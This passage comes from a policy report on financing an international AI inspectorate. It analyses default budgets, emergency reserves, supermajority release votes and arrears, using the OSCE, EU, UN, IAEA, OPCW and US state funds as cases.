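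Inflation caused much of the strain. In October 2025 the secretary general, Sinirlioğlu (2025), in *Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council*, put accumulated inflation in Austria, where the OSCE has its headquarters, at 27.4 per cent over the years without a budget. At Austrian prices, €138.2 million then bought only as much as €108.5 million had bought at the start, a loss of more than a fifth:

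*138.2 ÷ 1.274 ≈ 108.5*

This is a rough measure, because about half the budget pays for missions in the Balkans, Moldova and Central Asia, where prices rose at different rates.

Some parts of the organisation had 20 to 30 per cent of their posts vacant. By October 2025 the Secretariat expected to be about €2.1 million short for the year. Sinirlioğlu warned that it would be unable to pay for energy, basic computer services or interpreters at official meetings, including the foreign ministers' meeting in December. At the end of the month members let the Secretariat spend €2,028,500 from the previous year's surplus, according to the OSCE's *2025 Additional and Revised Provisional Expenditure Authorization for the Secretariat* (2025). Canada supported the decision but called this piecemeal approach bad financial management. The basic allotments continued automatically, but the extra money needed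 the consent of all 57 states, so any one of them could have blocked it.

The OSCE was short of money for some purposes and had too much for others. Its core budget ended 2023 with a surplus of €8.7 million, although the secretary general had to set up a voluntary fund that year for basic running costs. The surplus came partly from interest and partly from money the old budget still brought in for a project office in Ukraine that had already closed. Managers had no authority to spend the office's money on anything else. Under the regulations, only the council of member states can move money between main programmes or shift more than a tenth of a smaller programme's budget.

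The list of staff posts was just as rigid. Sinirlioğlu wanted members to set the number and level of posts in each part of the organisation and let its head decide where to use them. Heads of missions had told members that without this freedom they could not make the cuts governments were demanding.

Donors filled some of the gaps. Voluntary contributions to the OSCE rose from €34.9 million in 2021 to €47.9 million in 2023. The frozen budget explains only part of the increase, because some of the money paid for new work in Ukraine. Even so, the OSCE came to rely more on money that governments could withdraw.

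Running on last year's budget could not save the OSCE's largest operation, which monitored the conflict in eastern Ukraine. That mission had a separate budget and a mandate that members had to renew by consensus. It closed after Russia refused to renew the mandate in March 2022. Mostly as a result, the OSCE's total dues fell from €229.6 million in 2021 to €138.2 million in 2023. An AI inspectorate whose powers expired every year could be shut down the same way, even if its budget were secure.

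### How the deadlock ended

Armenia and Azerbaijan settled their part of the dispute in 2025 and agreed to close the OSCE bodies that had mediated between them. By then the United States wanted a smaller organisation. Sinirlioğlu had proposed a 2026 budget 16.6 per cent larger than the 2021 one, largely to bring staff salaries into line with the UN's. The United States Mission to the OSCE called the increase "untenable" in its *Response to the Secretary General’s Presentation of the 2026 Unified Budget Proposal* (2025) and said that the OSCE had to stay within its current budget. In December the United States demanded a cut of more than 10 per cent and threatened to leave, according to Reuters' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026).

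On 19 March 2026, OSCE members approved a budget of €123,081,500 (OSCE, *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council*, 2026). That was 10.9 per cent less than in 2021. Adjusted for Austrian inflation up to October 2025, the cut was about 30 per cent.

In the previous section's five-bloc example, a high default prevented any cut. The OSCE's supporters were even better protected, because any one of them could have vetoed the new budget and kept the old €138.2 million. They still accepted the smaller sum, which the EU countries said was far from perfect but better than having no approved budget. The example assumed that nobody could leave, whereas the OSCE stood to lose the American dues altogether. The old budget was also so rigid that a smaller one, with money allocated where it was needed, may have been worth more to the organisation.

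The automatic budget withstood vetoes for four years but was cut within months of a large member threatening to leave, which is the most worrying part of this history for an AI agency. We can't conclude from one case that the threat caused the whole cut, since many governments were short of money and wanted savings too. But an automatic budget gives no protection against withdrawal, and a country with a large AI industry could make the same threat.

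The EU countries counted 405 full-time posts lost, while the OSCE (2026) said more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave. Many of the abolished posts were probably already vacant, which would explain most of the difference. *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved* (Italian Delegation to the OSCE, 2026) describes the cuts as evenly spread, with field missions losing 8 to 9 per cent and the autonomous institutions 8.1 per cent.

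The office that audits the OSCE and looks for fraud lost 82 per cent of its operating budget, which excludes staff, although auditors had warned that its capacity was already at a critical minimum. An agency whose budget renews automatically depends more on its auditors, so an AI agency's treaty could protect the audit office's budget separately.

OSCE members agreed on the 2027 budget before the year began, approving €123.2 million on 27 November 2026, an increase of 0.1 per cent, according to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026). Russia's envoy said his country had joined the consensus because spending on the human rights institutions would stay at its 2026 level. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Presentation of the 2027 Unified Budget Proposal* (2026), Britain had asked for an increase in line with inflation. Instead, the agreement included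 a temporary pay freeze, as Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) reports. An approved budget can evidently lose value to inflation, as an automatically renewed one does.

The effect of the OSCE's budget rule is hard to isolate because members were deadlocked on other matters too, and any budget rule would have been hard to operate in those conditions. In 2023 the organisation spent months without an external auditor because members could not agree on one. By October 2025 they had still not approved its accounts for 2022, 2023 or 2024. In early December 2026 they had not chosen a country to chair it in 2027 (Report, *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says*, 2026). Members also owed €23.9 million in dues at the end of 2025 (Büser, *Report of OSCE PA Treasurer*, 2026).

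The war and the other disputes probably did more than the rule to prolong the deadlock, since the OSCE had passed budgets late for decades without going years between them. The rule may still have contributed, because it let a government block a budget for four years without being blamed for closing the organisation.

In 2024 the OSCE's external auditor recommended adjusting the default budget for inflation, and a separate audit committee wanted the OSCE to release money every quarter instead of every month. In a statement to the council, the European Union (2024) supported quarterly payments and easier transfers between programmes, but only took note of the recommendation on inflation. Its members pay almost 60 per cent of the budget, and indexing would have raised their dues every year without a vote. Even governments that wanted the OSCE to have more money were cautious about indexing,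 so an AI agency's founders should expect resistance to it too.

### The European Union's monthly twelfths

The EU's rule is more detailed and seems stricter. Under Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, if a year begins without a budget, the EU faces a separate monthly limit for each budget chapter, a group of related spending lines. It may spend up to one twelfth of the chapter's appropriations from last year or one twelfth of what the new draft budget would give it, whichever is lower.

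Suppose a chapter had €1.2 billion last year. If the draft budget gives it €1.5 billion, the EU can spend €100 million a month on it, a twelfth of last year's amount. If the draft gives it €900 million, the limit falls to €75 million, a twelfth of the draft amount. Proposed cuts therefore take effect at once, while proposed increases have to wait. A new chapter gets nothing because it had no budget last year.

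Unlike the OSCE's rules, the article provides a way to spend above the monthly limit. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, can authorise the extra spending on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council decides by qualified majority, so one country can't block the money. The European Parliament then has 30 days to reduce the amount.

The EU's predecessor, the European Community, used monthly twelfths several times in the 1980s. In December 1979 the first directly elected Parliament rejected the 1980 budget, partly because it wanted to restrain farm spending, and the Community had no budget until July 1980. Parliament also rejected the 1985 budget, because it covered only ten months of farm costs, and the institutions did not agree on a new one until June 1985. The Community adopted its 1987 budget in February 1987 and its 1988 budget in May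 1988.

The EU has started every year since then with a budget. The change came just after the institutions agreed in 1988 on spending ceilings for several years at a time, which settled many of the largest arguments in advance. The ceilings may not be the only reason, because the institutions also had a booming single market to build. An AI agency could similarly negotiate total spending every five or seven years and leave only the details to the annual budget.

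Negotiations over long-term ceilings can also deadlock, because the Council must agree unanimously and Parliament must consent. Article 312 extends the final year's ceilings until there is an agreement. But the ceilings are only upper limits, so extending them doesn't authorise any spending or revive a programme whose legal basis has expired.

The EU came close to needing both articles in 2020. That November, Hungary and Poland blocked the ceilings for 2021 to 2027 over a law that would tie EU money to the rule of law. If the dispute had continued into January, the old ceilings would have carried over and spending would have been limited to the monthly twelfths. But many programmes, including those that supported poorer regions, were due to expire with the old ceilings, and new grants under them would have stalled. Hungary and Poland were among the largest recipients of this regional money.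 They dropped their vetoes in December in exchange for a declaration on how the Commission would apply the law.

In this case the default encouraged agreement because it hurt the countries blocking the deal. An AI agency would have little such leverage over a government that wanted fewer inspections, since a frozen budget would give that government part of what it wanted. The agency could gain leverage by providing services that powerful members value, such as certificates their companies need to sell abroad, and making those services depend on an approved budget.

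### Spain's extended budgets

Spain's constitution automatically extends the old budget, with no time limit, if parliament has not passed a new one by 1 January. The government extended the 2018 budget through 2019 and 2020. It later extended the 2023 budget into 2024, 2025 and 2026 because it lacked a reliable majority to pass another. By law, an extended budget excludes money for programmes that were due to end with the old one, so one-off spending does not become permanent.

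Spain coped better than the OSCE, and its economy grew faster than most in the euro area during these years. Its government had ways around the freeze that an international secretariat would lack. It raised pensions by decree, subject to a vote in parliament soon afterwards. In April 2025 it announced about €10.5 billion in extra defence and security spending without passing a new budget. Tax revenue also rose with prices and growth, whereas an agency's dues stay the same until members change the budget.

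Opposition parties complained that these workarounds let the government avoid parliament's main check on its spending. A director-general with similar freedom to add money during a deadlock would alarm the governments that fund the agency, so it probably needs a narrower power, such as permission to move existing money between inspections, testing and computing.

A budget that renews automatically does not always keep a government in office. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an early election after parliament rejected his 2019 budget, even though the old one remained in force. After 2023 he stayed in office without a new budget. Under the same rule, a government without a new budget may call an early election or stay on through years of stalemate, depending on what politicians expect to gain.

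### American stopgaps and the 2025 shutdown

Most US agencies need new spending laws every year. When Congress is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, which usually lets agencies spend at last year's rate for a few weeks or months. Each resolution needs a vote in Congress and the president's signature. Between fiscal years 1977 and 2026, Congress finished its regular spending bills on time in only four years. It funded all of fiscal 2025 through continuing resolutions.

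In autumn 2025 the US Congress failed to extend the previous year's funding in time. Republicans proposed an extension, but Senate Democrats withheld the votes it needed because they wanted to continue health insurance subsidies that were about to expire. Much of the government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, the longest shutdown in American history.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the shutdown would put about 750,000 federal employees on unpaid leave on any given day and, if it lasted six weeks, would permanently cost the economy about $11 billion in output. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons sent home about 1,400 staff and kept fewer than 400 at work. Since a domestic dispute could do this to a nuclear weapons agency, an AI inspectorate can't count on its importance to keep it open.

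The shutdown did a lot of harm, and the Democrats, who had withheld their consent, did not get the subsidies that were their main demand. They got a promise of a Senate vote, which they later lost, and the reversal of some layoffs.

Running on an old budget is much cheaper than shutting down, but it still causes delays and extra expense. Under a continuing resolution, agencies normally can't start new activities. In 2009 GAO studied six agencies, including the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration, and found that most had delayed hiring or contracts while waiting for full-year budgets. One delay added about $5.4 million to the cost of a federal prison in West Virginia. The veterans' hospital system estimated that one month under a continuing resolution cost it more than $1 million in lost productivity.

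Short extensions also made staff repeat work. When Congress passed several in a row, agencies had to divide their money again each time, and some issued a series of short contracts instead of one long one. The OSCE's audit committee preferred quarterly payments for a similar reason. An AI agency that rented computing power to test models would probably pay more if it could commit for only a month at a time.

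Much of this evidence comes from the agencies, which have an interest in describing late budgets as harmful. GAO has found that agencies adapt, for instance by scheduling contracts for later in the year, when Congress has usually finished the budget. Some of the harm comes from uncertainty about when an extension will end. An automatic budget with no end date would reduce that uncertainty, because managers would at least know how much they could spend if nothing changed.

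### The gap in the high seas treaty's draft rules

Governments writing rules for a new organisation can easily overlook the possibility that members won't agree on a budget. The 2023 treaty on protecting marine life in the high seas came into force in January 2026 and will have its own secretariat and compulsory dues. The treaty's draft rules, in the United Nations' *Financial rules governing the funding of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), require members to adopt a budget before each financial period begins. They cover late payment, supplementary budgets and cash shortfalls, but not what the secretariat may spend if members fail to agree.

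One option in the draft would apply the UN's financial rules to anything the treaty's rules don't cover. That would help little, since the UN had no usable default when its members deadlocked in 2005. The draft also has members set the scale of dues by consensus, which leaves the same doubt about what they would owe as MIRI's draft treaty does.

There is still time to fill the gap. The United Nations' *Item 5 (continued)* shows that negotiators issued a revised text at a later session, but they still disagreed about the financial rules when their preparatory talks ended in April 2026. They passed the unresolved wording to the first conference of the treaty's members, which organisers recommended holding in January 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026).

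Smaller bodies show that a default budget rule takes only a sentence or two to write. The financial rules of the Sava Commission, which manages a river basin in the western Balkans, authorise its secretary to collect and spend contributions until members adopt a late budget. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, a separate body of national legislators with its own budget, planned in July 2026 to freeze its budget in cash terms if members rejected the new one, and to keep spending in line with expected income.

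### If the work grows faster than the budget

The OSCE lost about a fifth of its purchasing power and was struggling to pay for electricity. The same budget freeze would have been harder on an AI regulator. Suppose the $500 million example agency inspects 1,000 computing sites, which gives it $500,000 for each. If its budget froze while prices rose by 27.4 per cent, it could buy only what $392 million had bought before. If the number of sites also doubled, it would have about $196,000 per site at the original prices, a fall of 61 per cent.

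Even with indexing, this agency would have half as much money per site. New kinds of work would suffer more, as they do under the EU's rule and American continuing resolutions. If developers found a way to train powerful models across thousands of small sites, the agency might have the money to investigate but lack the authority to spend it on a new programme.

The founders could reduce this risk by giving the inspectorate one broad budget line and letting the director-general move staff and money within it. They could also let a qualified majority approve extra money during a deadlock, as the EU does. No single state could then veto emergency spending, though the largest payers might object to being outvoted. A stronger measure would be to link the default budget to the number of declared sites, so that it rose automatically as sites were added. None of the OSCE, the EU, Spain or the United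 States does anything similar, so there is no record of whether members would tolerate the increases.

The record also leaves out the cases where a continuing budget works best. If members know they will gain nothing by blocking a budget, they may agree on a new one every December and never use the default. This may have contributed to the EU's long run of timely budgets since 1988, but nobody can tell how much. The OSCE and Spain attract attention because their members or parties could not agree, so comparing them with bodies that pass budgets on time would make the rule look more harmful than it is.

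## Reserves that only a supermajority can release

An agency whose budget renews automatically can still run out of cash if a large member pays late or an accident costs more than budgeted. The three-part design covers such shortfalls with a reserve that only a supermajority of members can release. At the United Nations and the IAEA, by contrast, members vote in advance on a fund's size and permitted uses, and the head of the agency then draws on it without asking them again.

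### Late payments and emergencies

Suppose a member of the $500 million example agency owes $50 million in January and pays in September. The agency needs an eight-month loan. Members have already approved the spending, the accounts show how much is missing, and the late dues will repay the loan.

Now suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control, and the agency needs $30 million to hire investigators and rent computing power. Nobody has approved that spending, and no late payment will arrive to refill the reserve. Someone also has to judge whether the event is serious enough to justify using the reserve, and the government of the developer's country may sincerely think it isn't.

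A two-thirds vote makes more sense for emergencies than for late payments, because members would be approving new spending. When a payment is late, a vote only reopens a budget that members have already adopted and gives an ally of the late payer another chance to stop the spending.

The two needs also call for different financial rules. An AI agency could set them up like this:

| | Reserve for late payments | Reserve for emergencies |
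|---|---|---|
| Filled from | One advance from each member, in proportion to its dues | A small yearly charge, budget surpluses or gifts |
| Capped at | A set number of weeks' spending, or the largest member's yearly dues | The cost of the worst incident members want to be ready for |
| Invested in | Bank deposits and government bills that mature within months | The same, plus some safe bonds lasting a few years |
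| Repaid from | The late dues | Later budgets or a special charge |

A single reserve for emergencies and late dues is simpler than two, but covering late dues can use up the money that members meant for emergencies. The UN General Assembly accepted this risk in 1992 when it created a $150 million Peacekeeping Reserve Fund, which the Secretary-General could use for unforeseen costs and for approved operations whose dues had not yet arrived.

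The right size for the late-payment reserve depends on how dues are divided among members. A reserve of $100 million would fund the example agency for about ten weeks. With per-head dues, it would cover a full year's default by India, the largest payer at $89 million. Under the UN scale, it would fall just short of the $110 million the United States would owe, and if dues followed computing power, it would cover little more than a quarter of the American share. To raise the $100 million at once, members would have to advance about 1.2 cents per person, on top of annual dues of 6 cents.

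### The UN Working Capital Fund

The UN's main reserve against late payment is its Working Capital Fund, which the UN General Assembly's *Фонд оборотных средств на 2026 год* (2025) set at $250 million for 2026. Members pay into the fund according to the scale of assessments. The UN credits their earlier advances, so they owe new money only when the fund or their share of it grows.

The Secretary-General may draw on the fund to pay for budgeted work until dues arrive, and must repay it as soon as they do. He may also use it for unforeseen expenses within limits the Assembly approved, and must then budget for the repayment. For a few other purposes, such as paying insurance premiums in advance, he needs the consent of the Assembly's advisory committee on budgets. If the fund runs out, he may borrow from other accounts under his control.

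The United Nations budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, or about $66 million a week, so the fund covers less than four weeks of spending. In October 2026 members owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, nearly six times as much as the fund is supposed to hold, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

Members have been reluctant to enlarge the fund. In 2022 the Secretary-General repeated a request to add $200 million, which would have brought it to $350 million, according to his controller (United Nations, 2022). The Assembly's budget committee recommended adding $100 million. The draft resolution, *Improving the financial situation of the United Nations* (UN General Assembly, 2022), took this from money left over from 2021 and described the increase as exceptional.

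The UN has also failed to refill the fund. In September 2024 it borrowed all $250 million to help pay its staff. It then took $226.9 million from another reserve, the Special Account, in October, and $130 million from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals in November. Large payments in late December allowed it to repay the last two loans but not the first, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025). Pollard's *The United Nations Financial Situation* (2025) shows that the Working Capital Fund was empty in September 2024, December 2024 and September 2025.

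A loan meant to last a few weeks had become permanent. An AI agency could require late dues to go into the reserve before it spent any of them on new work. It would then have to cut spending earlier in a bad year, but it would not start the next year with an empty reserve.

### Credits for money that never arrived

For about 75 years, the UN's rules made it harder for the organization to build up cash. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to return unspent money to members as credits against future dues, even if it had underspent because members hadn't paid.

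If the example agency had the same rule, one member could do lasting damage. Suppose a member with a 20 per cent share stops paying. The agency collects $400 million and spends all of it, which is $100 million less than its budget. It then owes members $100 million in credits, including $20 million for the member that paid nothing. The others deduct their $80 million from next year's dues, so the agency collects $320 million. If it spends all of that, it collects only $256 million the year after. Its income falls by a fifth every year, even though no other member has stopped paying:

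*next year's income = 400 − 0.8 × (500 − this year's income) = 0.8 × this year's income*

The UN's credits take longer to reach members, but they reduce its cash in the same way. In 2025 officials asked to put $298.9 million of credits into a reserve instead of returning them. The UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* made a smaller change. From January 2026, credits reduce whatever a member already owes before reducing its new dues. Countries that have paid in full can still deduct their credits from their dues.

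The Assembly made the larger change on 30 June 2026, when it agreed to return unspent money only if the UN had received it, as UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN will record the rest in separate accounts for members that haven't paid in full. With this method, the example agency would return nothing and collect $400 million again the next year.

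The UN's controller had expected to return $1.5 billion in less than 12 months, but the new method cut this to around $320 million (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*). He said that without the new method, the regular budget alone would have lost $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of its 2026 total (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026).

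The new method is a four-year trial, and some members were cautious about it. In a May debate, Britain said it was untenable for the UN to return money it had never received, but warned that a badly designed change might affect whether members paid on time, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026).

The change also adds nothing to the reserve. If members pay off so many old debts that the UN receives more than a full year's dues, it must return the excess to them. An AI agency's treaty could instead send every cash surplus to the reserve until the reserve reached its cap, and return only the rest. That would refill the reserve without asking parliaments for new money, although members might suspect the secretariat of inflating its budget to create surpluses.

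### The nuclear and health agencies

The IAEA resembles an AI inspectorate more than the UN does, and its reserve is smaller relative to its budget. The IAEA's *The Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2024) set the fund at €15.21 million and authorised the director general to make advances from it. The United States and China together provide roughly $250 million a year, or 45 per cent of the agency's budget, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. That implies a total budget of about $550 million, so the fund would cover less than two weeks of spending.

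When both countries paid late, the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency might be unable to meet its legal obligations. EU countries said the shortage underlined the importance of the fund (*EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business*, 2025). Members then considered a proposal to enlarge the fund alongside the 2027 budget (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5*).

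Forethought notes that the IAEA's conference needs a two-thirds majority for financial decisions, so a minority of members can keep the reserve fund small. But once the conference has approved the fund for the year, those members get no vote on individual advances. This timing would matter a lot for an AI agency, because members would set the size of the reserve before they knew whose laboratories the agency would be investigating when it needed the money.

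The World Health Organization set up a separate fund, the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, in 2015 after its slow response to Ebola in West Africa. Officials can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours, and larger sums soon afterwards, without a vote by member states. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2018, the WHO released $1 million almost at once.

The health fund's weakness is that it relies on voluntary contributions, which have usually left it well below its target of $100 million. An AI agency could copy the fund's quick release of money but fill its own reserve from dues.

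### What happened in American states

International agencies have little experience with reserves that need a supermajority vote for each release, but American states have more. Nearly all states have to balance their operating budgets, so they keep rainy-day funds for recessions, and several have made those funds hard to withdraw from.

Texas fills its reserve fund from taxes on oil and gas production and caps it at 10 per cent of certain revenue from the previous two-year budget period. Legislators need the votes of three fifths of the members present in each house to cover some kinds of shortfall, and two thirds to spend the money on anything else. Louisiana requires the votes of two thirds of each house, allows withdrawals only when revenue falls or a deficit is expected, and lets legislators take no more than a third of the fund. Alaska generally requires the votes of three quarters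 of each house to spend from its largest reserve.

In 2011 Texas had more than $9 billion in its reserve fund and faced a two-year budget gap that some estimates put at $27 billion. Legislators released about $3.2 billion to finish the current budget period. They left the rest in the fund and gave schools about $4 billion less than the existing formulas would have provided. The supermajority rule may have mattered less than it seems, because the governor and much of the Republican majority opposed spending more anyway.

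Louisiana's rule had a clearer effect in February 2017. The governor wanted about $120 million from the fund to help close a $304 million gap. House Republicans, whose votes he needed, held out for deeper spending cuts, and the legislature released $99 million.

In 2015, the Democratic minority in Alaska's legislature used the three-quarters rule to get more spending, refusing to open the reserve until the majority restored some money for schools. The state warned about 10,000 employees of possible layoffs before the two sides agreed. The rule also failed to preserve the fund, which fell from about $10 billion in 2015 to around $2 billion four years later because oil revenue had collapsed and legislators found the alternatives to spending it worse.

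A supermajority rule lets a minority of states block a release until it wins concessions, which can have nothing to do with the reserve. In an AI agency, a bloc of states could refuse to release money for an accident investigation unless the agency dropped an unrelated inspection.

Brian Knight and Arik Levinson, in *Rainy Day Funds and State Government Savings* (1999), followed states from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s and found that each dollar in a rainy-day fund raised a state's total savings by about a dollar. In *Are State Budget Stabilization Funds Only the Illusion of Savings?* (2003), Gary Wagner found a gain of only about half that, because states with these funds kept less money in their ordinary accounts.

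Strict rules seem to help, particularly rules that require deposits. Russell Sobel and Randall Holcombe (1996) compared how states fared in the recession of 1990–91 and found that having a fund did little to reduce tax rises and spending cuts unless deposits were compulsory. Wagner and Erick Elder (2005) found that spending fluctuated up to about 20 per cent less over the business cycle in states with strict rules for deposits and withdrawals, but that states with weak rules saw no clear benefit.

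This evidence supports compulsory deposits better than it supports a supermajority vote. The studies group several kinds of strictness together, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the vote. Cautious states may also be more likely to adopt strict rules, so some of the apparent benefit of the rules may come from the caution. A recession harms every part of a state at once, which gives legislators from all parties some reason to open the fund. An AI agency's members would have no such common interest if the reserve were paying to investigate one of them.

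### Who could block a release

If the agency has 193 members with one vote each and releasing the reserve requires a two-thirds majority, a release takes 129 votes and 65 states can block it. The 65 least populous countries have about 1 per cent of the world's people. They are unlikely to act as a bloc on their own, but a large power that wanted to block funding for an investigation would need only 64 allies, and it could offer them trade or aid.

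If votes were weighted by population, India and China could together block any release that required a two-thirds majority, because they have just over a third of the world's people. The table shows how this changes with the threshold.

| Votes needed for release | States needed, of 193 | States that can block | India and China, if votes follow population |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 97 | 97 | Can't block, even together |
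| Three fifths | 116 | 78 | Can't block, even together |
| Two thirds | 129 | 65 | Can block together |
| Three quarters | 145 | 49 | Can block together |
| 85 per cent | 165 | 29 | Either can block alone |

Lowering the requirement from two thirds to three fifths would therefore take away India and China's joint veto. They may also lose it without any change to the rule, since UN projections imply their combined share will fall to about 30 per cent by 2050. If votes followed dues under the UN scale, the United States and China would together have 42 per cent of the votes, enough to block a two-thirds majority. If both dues and votes followed computing power, the United States would have 75 per cent of the votes and could approve or block any release alone.

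The treaty also has to say whether a release needs two thirds of all members or two thirds of those present and voting. In May 2006, the General Assembly voted 121 to 50 on the Secretary-General's reforms. The 121 were more than two thirds of those voting yes or no, but fewer than the 128 that would have made two thirds of the UN's 191 members at the time. If the rule counts all members, a government can help block a release by not attending, without having to explain itself. Counting only members present and voting is safer for the agency.

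If a simple majority could release the reserve, members could vote every December to spend it instead of raising dues, and it would be empty when a large payer defaulted. But under a two-thirds rule, a state under investigation could block reserve money for its investigators with little more than a third of the votes.

Barring that state from the vote is an obvious remedy, but its effect depends on the voting system. With equal votes it does almost nothing, because 65 of the remaining 192 members can still block a release. If votes follow population and China is the state under investigation, India's share of the remaining votes rises to only about 21 per cent, so it can't block a release alone. The rule would need a precise definition of "under investigation", or the secretariat could take away critics' votes by opening investigations into them.

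### Automatic release and small sums

To cover late payments, the treaty could let the director-general borrow from the reserve without a vote once the agency has less than 60 days' spending in the bank and some dues are more than 60 days overdue. The loan could not exceed the overdue amount, and an outside auditor would confirm the figures.

If a member withheld $100 million and everyone else paid in January, cash would fall below the limit in the second half of August, about two months before the agency ran out. The reserve would then be released automatically, so the member withholding its dues could not block the release by organising votes against it. But automatic release also makes late payment less disruptive, which weakens the pressure on governments to pay on time.

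Emergencies are harder to define in advance. The World Bank tried to do so for its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017. The facility sold bonds to investors and was supposed to pay poor countries automatically once an outbreak met set conditions. The Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few of the deaths were in a second country. For COVID-19, the conditions included a 12-week wait. The bonds released about $196 million in April 2020, more than a month after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic.

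An AI agency could write triggers that depend on its own findings, such as the discovery of an undeclared cluster above the treaty's size limit. The country concerned would probably dispute the finding, so an independent panel would have to rule on it within days. No list of triggers written today will cover every way an AI system might cause an accident ten years from now.

A small sum under the director-general's control fills some of that gap. In recent years the UN General Assembly has let the Secretary-General commit up to $8 million a year on his own authority for urgent matters of peace and security. Similar authority over $5 million would let the AI agency's director-general pay for a few weeks of investigation while members debated the rest. If the director-general misused all of it, the agency would lose 1 per cent of its annual budget.

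For larger sums, members could lower the threshold in defined circumstances instead of abolishing it. Washington State's legislature normally needs three fifths of each house to withdraw money from its rainy-day fund, but a simple majority is enough if forecasters expect employment to grow by less than 1 per cent, or if the governor declares an emergency after a catastrophe. An AI agency might likewise require two thirds in ordinary times and a simple majority once its independent panel had confirmed a serious incident. A state that wanted to block a release would then need 97 votes instead of 65.

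The treaty could also release money by default unless members vote to stop it. World Trade Organization dispute rulings similarly take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. In MIRI's draft treaty, emergency training limits lapse unless the council approves them, but an AI agency could let an emergency release of up to $20 million stand unless a majority of members voted within 30 days to end it. Governments that distrust the director-general would dislike this, because the agency would have spent some of the money by then. But if an investigation had to wait for their consent, the evidence might be gone before it began.

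## What happens when a large member stops paying

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects weapons sites and oversees the destruction of what it finds, had an agreed budget of about €83 million for 2026. Members must pay their dues in full within 30 days of receiving the bill (OPCW, 2025). In November 2026 the director-general told them that a quarter of the money was missing (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). By October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The agency had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large stocks of undeclared weapons.

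An automatic continuing budget would not have helped, because the OPCW already had a budget. Such a rule preserves the agency's authority to spend and, if drafted well, members' duty to pay, but it doesn't provide cash when members fail to pay. The United States owed about €13.6 million in dues, more than the whole reserve, and other members were also late.

Governments sometimes withhold money even from agencies they approve of. Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had said two leading nonproliferation agencies advanced American security, yet their funding was still in trouble.

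### The UN's cash shortage

The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025. Yeo (2026) told a congressional hearing that the country's unpaid dues had passed $2 billion, 95 per cent of what all members owed that budget. The US paid around $160 million early in 2026, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*, and $725 million in September. Infobae's *Marco Rubio pidió una reforma de la ONU y cuestionó el gasto* (2026) reports that the September payment settled the US dues for 2025, so the last of that money arrived about 19 months late.

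At the end of September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget, about 90% of the total arrears, and another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Business Standard puts all members' peacekeeping debts at $4.1 billion, up from $3.7 billion a year earlier, so the September payments eased only part of the shortage.

The UN responded by cutting spending and posts. Its regular budget for 2026 was $270 million lower than for 2025, according to IISD, a cut of about 7 per cent. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* reports that the UN Secretariat has cut 3,116 posts. The UN also cut its 2025–26 peacekeeping budget by 15 per cent and troop levels by a quarter, according to the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American funding of the UN.

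*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) argues that these cuts address spending but not the loss of income. A smaller budget also means smaller bills for the members that do pay. If the United States withheld its 22 per cent of the example agency's $500 million budget, the agency would collect $390 million. If members then cut the budget to $390 million and the United States still paid nothing, the agency would collect only $304 million the next year.

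The agency should therefore reduce its spending but leave the dues unchanged until it has replaced the missing money. An automatic continuing budget makes this easier, because the old dues stay in force unless members agree to lower them. Members that pay in full may resent getting less work for the same money, but if the dues were lowered instead, one government's default would reduce everyone's contribution.

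The September payment gave the UN more time. Before it arrived, the UN finance expert Ronny Patz expected that a large American payment would get the UN through the year with no reserves, according to The Korea Times' *US plans $725 mil. payment towards its large UN debt* (2026). Guterres has proposed a $3.3 billion budget for 2027, a further cut of 1.2 per cent, and members are due to agree on it by the end of December.

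Withholding may also have got the United States some of what it wanted. The American envoy for UN reform welcomed the leaner 2026 budget and asked for more changes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration reportedly told other members in April that it would pay a significant part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and abolished more senior posts. American critics also complained that the dues were unfair. Schaefer (2026) told the same hearing as Yeo that over two thirds of members pay less than their share of world income would imply, but the United States is one of them because of the 22 per cent ceiling.

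A large member of an AI agency could similarly demand concessions before it pays, perhaps over inspections. The UN's experience also suggests sending each member a single bill. The UN charges separately for most peacekeeping missions, which has let the United States choose which ones to fund. The AI agency's members could approve separate budgets for inspections and research but combine them in one bill, and the agency could apply any partial payment to inspections first.

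### When a large payer leaves

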